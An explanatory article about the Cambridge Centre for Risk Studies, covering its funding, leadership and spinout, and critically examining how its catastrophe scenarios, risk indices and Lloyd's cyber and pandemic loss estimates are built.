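# The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and its catastrophe and technology scenarios

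## What the centre is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies is a research centre at the University of Cambridge's Judge Business School. Four people founded it in 2009. Its researchers study rare disasters that spread widely, such as pandemics, financial crashes and cyber attacks on power grids, and estimate what these would cost economies, companies and insurers. Much of its work takes the form of catastrophe scenarios, which are detailed accounts of imagined but plausible disasters, with estimated losses. The scenarios describe what would follow if a disaster happened, rather than forecasting that it will, and a company can use them to check whether it could bear the cost. Insurers, banks and other large firms help pay for this work and have a say in what the centre studies.

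### Why insurers need imagined disasters

An insurer can price fire cover for houses from decades of claims, because some houses burn every year, mostly one at a time, and one year's claims are a fair guide to the next year's. New threats have no such record. When the centre's researchers began to model cyber attacks for insurers in the mid-2010s, they had no earlier models to copy and "almost no insurance loss data", according to the University of Cambridge's *Developing cyber risk management for Lloyd's of London*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of research. Insurers must still hold capital against these threats, because regulators want to know that they could pay their policyholders after an extreme event, including one so severe that it might come once in a century.

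Insurers describe how rare a loss is by its return period. An insurer has a 1% chance of meeting or exceeding its 1-in-100-year loss in any one year. Such losses need not be a century apart. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Ten years of records will contain no 1-in-100-year loss about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so an insurer can learn little about its worst year from a decade without one.

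Insurers also face accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 firms cyber policies with a limit of £1 million each. In an ordinary year, criminals break into ten of the firms separately, and the insurer pays at most £10 million. But if 400 of the firms use the same program and a corrupted update shuts them all down on the same morning, the insurer could have to pay £400 million.

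A stress test checks whether a firm or market could bear the losses in a given scenario. If the insurer in the example has £300 million of capital, it fails the test. It can then sell fewer policies to users of that program, raise more capital, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

The damage can spread beyond the policyholders. A shop that orders its stock from one of the 400 firms can run out, and a bank that lent to another can go unpaid, even though nobody hacked the shop or the bank. Systemic risk is the risk of an event that spreads this way through connected systems and harms many firms, sectors or countries at once.

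The scenario substitutes for the claims history that the insurer lacks. Its weakness is that whoever writes it also decides how many firms the bad update reaches, and an insurer that fails at 400 firms would pass at 200.

### Founding

The founders started the centre after the 2008 financial crisis, a systemic event. According to the University of Cambridge, professional risk managers at the time tended to ignore threats outside their own control, and the early interest came instead from senior officers of global corporations, government departments and long-term investors. Danny Ralph, one of the founders, said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Meet our inspiring Cambridge MBA professors* (2023) that the centre was in many ways trying "to document the bloody obvious", since floods, pestilence and wars are in the Bible.

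The founders contributed methods from two fields, the study of complex systems and catastrophe modelling. Complex systems are networks in which a failure at one point cascades to others by routes that are hard to foresee. Catastrophe models, which insurers already used for natural disasters, are computer programs that simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes and calculate the damage each would do to a set of insured buildings. They produce a range of possible losses, with a probability for each level. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies says it grew out of the overlap between these interests, and that being based in a business school led it to focus on companies and their problems.

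The directors of the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies reviewed its first ten years in its *Research and Activities Prospectus 2019* (2019), a document for existing and possible supporters. By then the researchers had gone from drawing up a list of threats to estimating the cost of more than 12,000 scenarios in 22 categories, including market crashes, volcanoes and cyber attacks. They had also begun to standardise how rare a scenario should be, for example by choosing 1-in-100-year events, so that users could compare very different threats.

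### The people in charge

Ralph is the academic director. *Professor Danny Ralph*, a profile on the site of the university's Centre for Science and Policy, still listed him in that role in August 2026. He is a professor of operations research, the mathematics of decisions, and his field is optimisation. He came to Cambridge from a mathematics department in Melbourne.

Michelle Tuveson is the centre's executive director and chairs its advisory board. She previously worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the research organisation MITRE. Her job includes building partnerships with companies and governments, and the 2019 prospectus directed potential funders to her.

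Trevor Maynard, an actuary with a doctorate in statistics, is director of systemic risk and vice chair of the board. He spent 16 years at Lloyd's, the London insurance market whose members underwrite through groups called syndicates. There he ran the emerging risks team, then exposure management, and finally innovation, according to Risilience's *Dr. Trevor Maynard joins the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies*. In 2019 he represented Lloyd's on the centre's advisory board. He later joined the centre as a senior risk advisor, and by January 2022 he was directing its research on systemic risk.

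Andrew Coburn is a founder member of the centre, was its chief scientist for many years, and is now its chief scientific advisor. He also helped to develop the first catastrophe models for insurers and worked for 20 years with Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that sells such models and later built a commercial cyber model on the centre's work. In June 2026 the centre's staff page, *The Centre for Risk Studies team*, still listed him as one of RMS's senior managers, but that entry is years out of date. He was already only a consultant to RMS in 2019, and the programme of the centre's *13th Risk Summit (2022)* (2022) listed him as chief executive of Risilience, a company that grew out of the centre. He has since given up that post. Risilience (2026) announced on 6 May that Angela Brown, its chief product officer, would become chief executive and Coburn chairman, and confirmed that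 he remained the centre's chief scientific advisor.

The advisory board advises these executives. In 2019 it had 13 members and two academic advisors. Five of the 13 members came from insurers, insurance markets or insurance brokers: AIG, AXA XL, Lloyd's, Pool Re and Willis Towers Watson. Six came from RMS, the banks Citi and HSBC, the oil company BP, Lockheed Martin and the consultancy McKinsey. The other two came from the Institute of Risk Management and the Lighthill Risk Network, which links insurers with academic research.

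Much of that pattern survives. In November 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Centre for Risk Studies Advisory Board* page still listed Tuveson and Maynard as chair and vice chair, with ten others under the heading of supporting organisations. AXA XL, Pool Re, Citi and McKinsey still had seats, and the reinsurer RenaissanceRe, the broker Howden, the investment manager abrdn and Risilience had joined them. The heading is used loosely, since the ten include the chief risk officer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a seat does not prove that the member's employer pays anything. Lloyd's had no representative on the board, but that does not mean its relationship with the centre has ended. Taha Tariq, who led the centre's geopolitical research from 2022 to 2025, completed projects for Lloyd's in those years.

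### What a funder pays for, and gets

The centre depends on outside supporters as well as the business school. In the 2019 prospectus, the centre's directors described outside money as donations that "guide components" of the research, and offered five levels of support.

| Level of support | What the money pays for | What the funder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | An endowment for a named centre or professorial chair | The name, with other terms open to discussion |
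| Research theme | A team on one subject, typically an investigator, a senior research associate and a research associate | A nomination to the advisory board; oversight of the theme's review meetings; a part in setting priorities for the theme and the wider programme |
| Researcher | Individual researchers in an area that matches the funder's interests | A nomination to the advisory board; a place at review meetings; a part in setting priorities; visits from the researcher |
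| Programme | General staffing and exploratory projects | No specific rights |
| Meetings | The annual Risk Summit and other events | Joint branding; a possible place on the organising committee; the chance to propose speakers |

The directors called this an indicative guide and gave no prices. They promised the most at the research theme level, where the team would discuss the funder's priorities with its senior managers and ensure that those priorities were "fully reflected in the research". Nothing in the terms allows a funder to approve, change or hold back a finding.

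Some supporters have paid for particular products. Lloyd's funded the 2015 and 2018 editions of the City Risk Index, a ranking of cities by the economic output they stand to lose. Lloyd's has since worked with the centre on a series of systemic risk scenarios.

In January 2022 the centre formed a larger partnership, a research consortium on systemic risks, according to Insurance Journal. The funding came from an international group of companies that included Pool Re, the mutual that reinsures terrorism risk in Great Britain. The government established Pool Re in 1993 because the ordinary market had failed. Pool Re's chief executive, Julian Enoizi, chaired the consortium, which covered pandemics, cyber threats, geopolitical change, financial crisis and climate change. Researchers would help design new ways for companies, investors and the state to share such losses, for example bonds that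 pay out when a measured quantity passes a set level, with no need to assess the damage. They would then evaluate each design for its return on insurers' capital and its benefit to consumers and society.

AXA joined this programme the following year, although its subsidiary AXA XL had held a board seat since at least 2019. In October 2023 AXA XL (2023) announced that it and the AXA Research Fund, the group's scientific philanthropy, had joined the centre's Systemic Risks Hub as founding partners. They chose to focus on the risks of the shift to a low-carbon economy. The hub appears to be the 2022 consortium under a new name, because the list of subjects is the same and the quotations from Coburn and Ralph are almost identical in both announcements. Neither announcement includes a figure for the centre's funding. The €250 million mentioned in AXA's announcement is the Research Fund's total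 budget since its launch, spread over more than 700 projects.

### Risilience

When Risilience launched in October 2021, Ralph said that companies had asked for years for an easier way to use the centre's research. Risilience already existed as Cantab Risk Research Ltd and had been developing applications with several large corporations. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Risk application* (2021) describes the product as a software platform on which a business builds a "digital twin", a numerical model of its operations and finances, and runs scenarios against it. The main application from the start was climate, including the climate risk reports that investors and regulators were beginning to expect.

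Risilience's founders came directly from the centre's executive team. Coburn became chief executive, Ralph chairman and Tuveson chief client officer. Simon Ruffle, until then the centre's director of research and innovation, became chief product officer. Investors including the insurance group Tokio Marine put in £6.05 million at the launch, and the company raised a further $26 million in February 2023 (Risilience, 2023). Its clients now include Barclays, Burberry and Reckitt.

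Research staff moved to Risilience as well. Tamara Evan, Jay Jung and Oliver Carpenter worked at the centre in 2019 and were at Risilience by the summit of June 2022. The centre seems to have shrunk. In 2019 it listed 17 researchers and research assistants below its four executives; the staff page of June 2026 listed two, alongside ten advisors and fellows. Coburn's entry casts doubt on that page's accuracy, and staff leave a research centre for many reasons, but the drop is too large to be explained by neglected web pages alone.

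The company also supports the centre. It was the "platform sponsor" of the 2024 summit, according to Risilience's *Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies Annual Risk Summit* (2024), and Coburn holds its seat on the advisory board. At the 2022 summit, its staff gave all four short talks on business risk and the environment. An undated Risilience staff listing, from before the change of chief executive, shows Ralph still as chairman and Tuveson as a senior advisor on strategy.

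### How independent is the work?

Funders help to choose what the centre studies. The prospectus offers them this role, and Tuveson welcomed the members of the 2022 consortium for "their guidance in steering our research". Some funders also sell cover for the risks the centre studies. Pool Re worked with the centre on cyber terrorism from 2015. It later told the university that one of the centre's reports had been particularly important in convincing the Treasury and others to let it extend its cover, a case that a report finding the threat negligible would have done little to support.

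This does not mean that anybody inflated the threat, and there is no public evidence that a funder has altered one of the centre's results. An insurer may benefit from an alarming number while it is making its case to government, but it needs an accurate one by the time it starts paying claims. An insurer that takes on a new risk loses money if the estimate is too low and ties up capital unnecessarily if it is too high.

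Funders' influence on the research agenda is better documented, and probably matters more. The 2022 consortium set out to develop new insurance products and public-private schemes, so its researchers began with a kind of answer in mind. An equally skilled team without insurers' backing might well have spent more time on prevention. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies has acknowledged something similar on its website, where it says it expects its more theoretical and fundamental research to need longer-term money from a public funder such as the Research Councils.

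The centre also has a practical reason to work with the industry, because only insurers know in detail which policies they have sold, to whom, and with what limits and exclusions. Without that knowledge, a university team could estimate the damage from a cyber attack but would have to guess how much of it insurers would pay for. Maynard's move from Lloyd's brought some of this knowledge in-house, but it also means that someone who once represented a funder now directs research that funders support. The Lloyd's testimonial in the university's 2021 case study came from the market's head of innovation, the post Maynard held in 2019.

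Ralph has worked for the university since March 2000, nine years before the centre existed, and his professorship does not depend on any one sponsor. Junior researchers are more exposed to a loss of sponsorship. According to the prospectus, company funding at the researcher level allows the centre to hire them, ideally on three-year contracts, and most funders had made commitments of several years for that reason.

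Risilience is a harder case because the centre's own leaders have the interest. Ralph, Tuveson and Coburn helped to found the company, whose selling point is that it applies the centre's frameworks, and a published finding that those frameworks worked badly would be awkward for it. Coburn's roles overlap most. According to the centre's staff page, he manages the advisory board and coordinates what the users of research want from the agenda. He also sits on that board for a supporting company, which he chairs. Spinouts of this kind are common at universities. All of this is public, so readers can allow for the interest, although disclosure does not remove it.

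Publication ought to be the best safeguard, since outsiders who can see the method can dispute the number. The centre makes many of its scenario reports free to download, but formal review by other academics is rarer. In 2021 the University of Cambridge put forward five pieces of research as the basis for the centre's influence on cyber insurance. One was a peer-reviewed journal article, and the other four were industry reports and a data standard. As evidence of the quality of those four, the university cited two nominations for industry awards and interest from Lloyd's and an insurance standards body.

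## How the centre turns a disaster into a loss figure

The centre has published enough of its method for an outsider to follow how it arrives at a dollar figure for a disaster. Its researchers pick a threat from a standard list, decide how rare the event should be, and write an account of what happens. They then estimate the damage and compare the economy's output with what it would have been without the disaster. Most of this is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to choose the inputs, especially the probabilities.

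### The list of threats

A risk taxonomy is a list of threats grouped into classes, families and types. Coburn, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management*, compiled the centre's list by going through world history year by year back to AD 1000 and noting what had caused each major disruption. They added near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which almost started a nuclear war, and catastrophes that scientists have only hypothesised. The list has 55 types of threat in 11 families and five classes.

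To qualify, a type of event had to have happened in the past 1,000 years, or to have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any one year. It also had to be big enough to do at least one of the following:

- kill more than 1,000 people, or injure or sicken more than 5,000
- interrupt normal life or business in a major region, or across an international industry, for over a week
- destroy $10 billion of property
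- cost at least one country 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year

Coburn and colleagues argued that few kinds of catastrophe are new. Terrorism, for example, is centuries old, although the scale of the 11 September attacks surprised almost everyone. The argument is weaker for technology, because computers appear only in the last few decades of a thousand years of chronicles.

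The *Cambridge Taxonomy of Business Risks* (2019), the centre's version for companies, lists 175 types of risk in 37 families and six classes. The researchers drew on the risks that companies declare in their regulatory filings and on a catalogue of firms that had got into trouble. Comparing the two, they concluded that companies underestimate governance risks, such as bad management and failed mergers, and overestimate geopolitical ones. Managers who write the filings may be reluctant to list themselves as a risk. Artificial intelligence was a single entry, in the same family as drones and the gig economy. The centre has since published a separate list for digital technology, the *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risk* (2025).

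### Choosing the event and writing the story

The 2014 team also had to decide how rare the events in the centre's scenarios should be. Investment managers tended to look at 1-in-20-year losses, European insurance rules required firms to model the 1-in-200-year loss, and some large reinsurers planned for 1 in 1,000. The team chose 1 in 100 as a standard, which it called "highly approximate" and meant only to stop the scenarios from differing wildly in likelihood. An event with a 1% chance a year is rare on its own, but if there are 55 such threats and they are independent, one will strike about every two years on average.

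The centre next writes a story of the disaster. At a seminar in March 2014 it presented three stories, about a war between China and Japan, a cyber catastrophe, and a pandemic named after São Paulo. According to the seminar's slides, *Emerging Risks Scenarios for Risk Management*, Gary Bowman handled the narratives and the effects on companies' operations, Scott Kelly the effects on the wider economy, and Louise Pryor, an actuary, the effects on an investment portfolio. Outside specialists also contributed, including political scientists for the war and computer security researchers for the cyber attack.

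The researchers also write milder and harsher versions of each event. The *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2018 Methodology* (2018) briefly defines up to three severities for each of 22 threats. The middle pandemic, which uses the São Paulo scenario, infects 43% of the population and kills 0.3% of those infected, while the worst kills 3%. The mildest cyber threat is a general rise in attacks that undermines trust in technology, the middle one is a long failure of a public cloud service, and the worst is an attack on the power grid that leaves a city without electricity for six months. The centre's 2015 scenario *Business Blackout* covers a grid attack in much more detail.

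### From damage to lost output

A disaster reduces what an economy can supply, because buildings are destroyed and workers stay at home. It also reduces demand, as households lose income, banks lend less and people lose confidence. Firms elsewhere then lose suppliers and customers, and share prices may fall. In a full scenario, the researchers trace the damage from direct loss to the wider economy and then to investments.

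They summarise the economic damage in one measure, GDP@Risk. In the methodology volume of *World Cities Risk 2015-2025* (2015), the centre defines it as the sum of GDP over five years on the baseline, the path the economy would have followed undisturbed, minus the sum over five years with the catastrophe:

GDP@Risk = (B₁ − C₁) + (B₂ − C₂) + … + (B₅ − C₅)

Here B is a year's GDP on the baseline and C is the same year's GDP after the catastrophe. The results volume of *World Cities Risk 2015-2025* (2015) gives the example of a severe earthquake hitting Taipei. The earthquake reduces the city's 2018 GDP from a baseline of $377bn to $273bn. Taipei loses $194bn of output over the four years it takes to recover. The centre put this at 4.4% of the $4,005bn that the city would have produced over ten years, although its own figures give 4.8%.

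The $194bn is a conditional loss, meaning the loss if the earthquake happens. Multiplying a conditional loss by the probability of the event gives the expected loss, so a $1bn loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance has an expected loss of $1m. Confusingly, the centre calls both GDP@Risk, sometimes on the same page. The totals in its indices are expected losses.

### From scenarios to an index

The Global Risk Index adds up expected losses across the world's main cities. There are thousands of combinations of city and threat, too many to write a full narrative for each, so the researchers reduce each one to a few numbers. They grade every city on how badly a threat would hurt it, how quickly it would recover, and how likely the threat is to strike there. Each grade corresponds to a number in a table.

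Suppose an invented city has a GDP of $100bn, with no growth, and its vulnerability grade implies a 10% shock. It loses $10bn in the first year. If it makes up 40% of that gap by the second year, 70% by the third, 90% by the fourth and all of it by the fifth, the later losses are $6bn, $3bn, $1bn and nothing, and the five-year loss is $20bn. If the event has a 0.5% chance each year, the expected loss is $100m a year.

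The researchers repeat this for each combination of city, threat and severity. For the first index, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2015) counted 301 cities × 18 threats × 3 severities = 16,254 scenarios. Most of the more than 12,000 scenarios in the centre's 2019 prospectus must also be combinations of this kind, such as a medium flood in Osaka.

The *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2019 Executive Summary* (2018) put the total for 279 cities at $577bn, or 1.57% of their GDP for 2019. Market crashes were the largest threat at $109bn, followed by wars between states at $83bn and tropical windstorms at $66bn. Cyber attack was sixth at $40bn, 7% of the total. The centre's 2019 prospectus puts the cities' share of world GDP at about half, but the index gives 41%. The higher figure may be left over from the 2015 study, whose 300 cities did produce about half.

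The total was 5.6% higher than the year before. Economic growth, which gave the cities more to lose, accounted for 4.0 percentage points of the rise, and changes in the level of risk accounted for 1.3. The centre warned that the published 2018 and 2019 indices were not directly comparable because GDP projections had been revised.

An expected loss also differs from what a threat costs in any actual year. *Risk Flashes for 2019* (Copic, 2019) listed pandemics at $49.9bn, but they cost far less than that in most years and trillions in a bad one. The *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2020* (2019), which appears to be the latest edition the centre has published, came out just before Covid-19. It put the total for all 22 threats at $584bn, as Osental (2019) reported in *Cambridge study reveals impact of risk scenarios to global GDP in 2020*.

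The centre added these losses together, assuming that events are generally independent. This assumption matters less for the average loss, because expected losses add up correctly even when one event makes another more likely, provided the damage from each stays the same. But the sum doesn't show how large losses could be in a bad year, which insurers need to know. Copic mapped which threats could trigger others, such as an earthquake that causes a tsunami, but the formulas in the 2018 methodology don't include these links.

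They also contain no term for damage that spreads from city to city. The 2019 summary describes a model in which trade carries the effects of a shock to unaffected cities, but the centre's web page for the *Cambridge Global Risk Index* lists contagion through the global economy as a planned addition. This is a significant gap for a research centre devoted to systemic risk, and it suggests that the index understates the cost of events that spread.

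Lloyd's City Risk Index presents the same research in another form. In the first edition, Lloyd's (2015) reported that 18 threats put $4.6trn of output at risk in 301 cities over ten years. The second and apparently latest edition, published in June 2018, covers the same 279 cities and 22 threats as the centre's own index. It gives losses per year instead, including $92bn for North American cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Index Shows $92B at Risk in North American Cities Each Year* (2018). Comparing the two editions' totals without adjusting for the different periods would wrongly suggest that the risk had fallen sharply.

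### The Lloyd's systemic risk scenarios

The centre's more recent work for Lloyd's returns to individual disasters, with nine systemic risk scenarios that include a cyber attack, a geopolitical conflict and extreme weather that causes food and water shortages. Lloyd's had published six of them by December 2024. According to Lloyd's *Building global resilience against systemic risk*, each scenario covers 107 countries at three severities, which Lloyd's calls major (the mildest), severe and extreme.

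The researchers use two models. The aggregating model is for a single event that spreads around the world, and they add up countries' losses to get regional and global totals. Lloyd's gives Covid-19 as an example. The non-aggregating model is for events whose damage is more local, such as volcanic eruptions. Each country's figure is the loss if the eruption happened there, so adding the figures would give the loss from eruptions in every country at once.

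The cyber scenario, which Lloyd's (2023) published that October, is an attack on a major financial payments system. Attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that banks use to verify payments, and the update reaches tens of thousands of networks. Customers cannot pay for goods, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The losses for eight world regions add up to $3.44trn, close to the published global figure of $3.5trn, as expected from a model that sums regional losses.

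The $3.5trn is the probability-weighted average of the five-year losses at the three severities. Lloyd's gave the severities probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, and estimated losses of $2.2trn for the mildest and $16trn for the worst. The probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5trn is about $138bn, close to the published expected loss of $140bn.

The announcement doesn't give the loss for the middle version, but the other figures imply it. The mildest version contributes 3.32% × $2.2trn, or $73bn, to the expected loss, and the worst contributes 0.12% × $16trn, or $19bn. That leaves about $46bn for the middle version, which has a probability of 0.50%, so its loss would be roughly $9trn. The mildest version has 84% of the total probability, so if such an attack did happen, the most likely loss would be $2.2trn rather than the $3.5trn in the headline.

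### One in 30, or one in 150?

The losses are consistent with one another, but Lloyd's gives two incompatible probabilities. It describes 3.32% as the chance of the event "in the next five years" and also labels it "1 in 30-year". An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has about a 16% chance of happening within five years (1 − (29/30)⁵), while a 3.32% chance over five years is equivalent to about 1 in 150 a year.

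| Severity | Five-year loss | Published probability | Published return period | Return period if the probability covers five years | Five-year chance if the probability is annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2trn | 3.32% | 1 in 30 | about 1 in 150 | 16% |
| Severe | about $9trn (implied) | 0.50% | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Extreme | $16trn | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 4,200 | 0.6% |

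Neither the announcement nor Lloyd's glossary for the series explains the mismatch. The glossary repeats it by defining probability as the likelihood over the next five years but giving "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reported both the 3.3% and the 1-in-30 figure without comment.

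The most likely explanation is that the percentages are annual. Dividing 1 by each percentage gives roughly the published return period, and that calculation works only for annual chances. The centre's 2018 methodology also multiplies a five-year loss by the average annual probability during an "outlook period", which was then three years. If the researchers used the same method for Lloyd's with a five-year outlook, someone could easily have mistaken the average annual chance during those five years for the chance over the whole period. This is an inference that only the centre or Lloyd's could confirm.

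The expected loss is $140bn a year on the annual reading and about $28bn a year on the five-year reading. An insurer that plans for 1-in-200-year events would have to take the $9trn version seriously on the annual reading, but could leave it out on the five-year one.

The Lloyd's (2024) pandemic scenario has the same problem. Its average loss of $13.6trn and expected loss of $396bn imply a total probability of 2.9%, again described as covering five years. That would make such a pandemic a 1-in-170-year event, whereas an annual probability of 2.9% would make it a 1-in-34-year event. The mildest version costs 1.1% of world output over five years. The influenza of 1918 and Covid-19 were both plausibly at least that bad, and they came about a century apart. Two events are little evidence, but they fit the annual reading somewhat better.

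### Where the probabilities come from

For some threats the probabilities have a solid basis. The centre could take the chance of a severe storm from maps of wind speeds at return periods from 50 to 1,000 years. It had much less evidence for cyber attacks. In 2015 it used GDP to give rich cities a high cyber threat grade, poor cities a low one and the rest a middle one, and it rated the quality of this data at 2 to 3 on a scale where 1 is best. The grades may be roughly right, because criminals do target wealth, but a rich city also loses more output in any given attack, so wealth raised its expected loss twice. By 2019 the centre was using its own cyber research as a source.

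The researchers also ask specialists for their judgement and scan recent events to decide whether a threat is growing. In 2021 the centre called for economic forecasts in a crisis to give each scenario a probability. Risilience's *Predicting impact* lists the possible sources of these probabilities as historical precedent, expert judgement, other economic models and statistics. These are all reasonable but differ greatly in reliability, and a percentage alone does not show which one produced it. For the payments attack, Lloyd's says only that the probabilities rest on "several risk factors". A figure of 3.32% looks far more exact than the "highly approximate" standard of 2014.

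An outside comparison is another reason to treat the probability given for the Lloyd's scenario with caution. The Record pointed out that the British government's worst case for the financial system was an attack on a single network, which the government thought had only a remote chance of happening. The Lloyd's scenario requires several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once, so one would expect it to be less likely. The comparison does not prove the probability wrong, because the two studies cover different places and periods.

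The centre tested its 2015 results. Windstorms have cost about 20% more than earthquakes over the past century, and in the model they cost 27% more. Eight of the ten cities that the reinsurer Swiss Re considered most exposed to natural disasters were also in the centre's top ten. These comparisons help to check the relative size of natural threats, but they do not cover the cost of cyber attacks. The centre acknowledged that its process was "not statistical" and gave no confidence interval for its total of $5.4trn over ten years. It considered the broad ranking of cities more robust than the exact order.

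### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures a flow of output, so the value of a destroyed building does not count as a loss, even though it is the main cost for a property insurer. Rebuilding even adds to GDP. Deaths count only to the extent that they reduce production. The centre chose GDP because it wanted to compare threats as different as a market crash and an earthquake, and counting deaths or repair costs would give more weight to the deadliest or most physically destructive ones. Lost output is also more closely related to what multinational companies care about, their sales and supply chains.

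The measure also gives more weight to rich places. In the 2015 study, Taipei and Tokyo had the largest expected losses in dollars, but as a share of output Manila came first, and Kabul and Port-au-Prince were in the top six. The centre also ignored any losses after five years, though it accepted that some economies never return to their old path.

The centre responds to much of this by saying that its scenarios are for testing preparedness. In the programme for the 2014 seminar, *Emerging Risks Scenarios for Risk Management*, it wrote that they "do not constitute predictions", and it has repeated the point in later reports. Lloyd's makes the same point in its glossary, but writes in its overview of the series that the analyses "forecast the impact, cost, and recovery" of the threats.

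This is a good answer for conditional losses, because a bank can test whether it would survive a week without payments, and fix any weaknesses it finds, without accepting any particular probability. It is a much weaker answer for the $140bn expected loss or for cyber attack's sixth place in the index, which both depend directly on how likely the centre thinks the event is.

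## The cyber catastrophe scenarios and how insurers used them

Between 2014 and 2019 the centre published five long scenarios about cyber attacks. Their headline figures are all conditional losses.

### A flaw in half the world's databases

In *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario*, Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014) imagined a software company, Sybil, with 300,000 business customers and about half the world market for databases. An insider hides malicious code in a routine upgrade. The code slowly puts small errors into customers' data and their backups without crashing anything, and nobody finds it for 15 months. By then firms can't tell which of their records are right, and people stop trusting computers in general.

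The team described Sybil as a "systemically important technology enterprise", a company whose products are so widely used that its failure would harm much of the economy. They adapted the term from banking, where regulators already monitored banks too interconnected to fail safely. Such a company creates concentration risk, the danger of many users depending on a few suppliers. Ruffle and colleagues suggested that organisations keep a second database system as well as spare copies of their data, since copies made by the same faulty software would contain the same errors.

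The researchers estimated the five-year loss of world output at $4.5trn in the mildest of four versions and $15trn in the worst. The two harshest versions differ only in how long the code stays hidden. At 15 months the loss is $8.8trn, and at 24 months it is $15trn, about 70% more. The researchers had little precedent for either figure.

The team used the centre's usual 1-in-100 standard for the probability. In the summary, it expresses this as "a 99% probability" that no cyber catastrophe of this severity will occur in the next year, but a few pages later it admits that the figure was "not rigorously determined".

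### Business Blackout

The centre's best-known scenario is *Business Blackout* (2015), which it wrote with Lloyd's. In it, an unidentified group gets malicious software into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, waits for months, then wrecks 50 generators on a July day. These are only about 7% of the region's large generators, but their sudden loss destabilises the grid, and undamaged generators disconnect to prevent further damage. The blackout covers fifteen states and Washington DC and leaves 93 million people without power. Half the area has electricity again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, partly because power companies will not reconnect their generators until they know what destroyed the others.

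The researchers wrote three versions, which differ in how long it takes to restore power to 90% of the region. The worst version, in which the attackers destroy 100 generators rather than 50, leads to about $1trn in lost output and $71.1bn in claims. Headlines often attach these two dollar figures to the scenario as a whole.

| Time to restore 90% of power | Generators destroyed | Outage-days | Direct losses | GDP lost over five years | Insurance claims | Claims as share of lost GDP |
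|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50 | 3.78 | $61bn | $243bn | $21.4bn | 8.8% |
| 3 weeks | 50 | 8.08 | $130bn | $544bn | $40.0bn | 7.3% |
| 4 weeks | 100 | 13.83 | $223bn | $1,024bn | $71.1bn | 6.9% |

Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) calculates how much electricity the region would go without. Because power returns gradually, the researchers added up the share of the region without power on each day. If everyone lost power for one day and half of them lost it for a second, the total would be 1.5 outage-days. The two-week version totals 3.78 outage-days, or 1.04% of a year. The region uses 951 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, so it would go without about 9.9 billion kWh.

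The researchers then calculated what the missing electricity costs users in each sector. Shops and wholesalers go without 0.387 billion kWh, at a cost of $37.08 per kWh, and so lose $14.35bn. Adding the losses of 15 other sectors, including households, brings the direct loss to $60.9bn.

The weak point is the prices, which come from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria because nobody had published American figures in the same detail. They cover outages of only up to 48 hours. The cost per kWh falls as an outage lengthens (for shops, from $81 in a four-hour outage to $37 in a two-day one), so applying the 48-hour price to a blackout of several weeks probably overstates the direct loss. Lloyd's presents it as a worst case. Pricing by electricity use also produces some odd results. Finance and insurance lose $1.8bn in a region that includes Wall Street, while hotels and restaurants lose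 $5.6bn.

The GDP figure comes from a separate calculation. The researchers assumed that, wherever the power was off, exports stopped and consumption and labour productivity halved. They also cut confidence across the economy, by 5% in the two-week version and 20% in the four-week one, and entered these assumptions into a commercial model of the world economy. The four-week version has 3.7 times as many outage-days as the two-week one but 4.2 times the loss of GDP. The researchers set the size of the confidence shock by judgement, and it matters more as the scenario gets worse.

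### How likely is the blackout?

Lloyd's (2015) described the blackout as unlikely but said it belonged to a class of events "well within" the European 1-in-200-year benchmark. An analysis in the appendix might seem to support this. The researchers used 1,102 American power cuts from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much electricity users would lose in a cut of a given rarity. By that measure, even the four-week blackout would be more common than a 1-in-100-year event.

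The data are unsuitable for that use. One entry is for a thunderstorm in July 2012 that supposedly removed 330,000 megawatts of capacity in one grid region and cut off 153 million customers. That region and its neighbour had a combined peak demand of 194,000 megawatts and a population of 93 million. Somebody may have entered a customer count in the megawatts column. Several of the largest entries have the same fault, and the largest events determine a curve of this kind. Even if the data were accurate, a history of storms and equipment faults would be of little use for estimating how often somebody attacks power stations.

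### From blackout to claims

Damage to the generators accounts for only 3% of the claims in the two-week version. Most of the rest comes from firms that lose income or are sued.

| Who claims, and for what | 2-week version | 4-week version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the blackout, for lost income | $6.8bn | $25.5bn |
| Firms in the blackout, for lawsuits against them | $3.1bn | $12.5bn |
| Power companies, for lost income | $3.8bn | $11.5bn |
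| Firms elsewhere, for the loss of a vital supplier | $2.9bn | $12.3bn |
| Makers of equipment and software, for lawsuits by power companies | $2.3bn | $3.2bn |
| Firms and households, for spoiled goods | $1.1bn | $1.4bn |
| Firms elsewhere, for lawsuits by shareholders | $0.7bn | $3.0bn |
| Power companies, for damaged generators | $0.6bn | $1.6bn |
| Others, including cancelled events | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |

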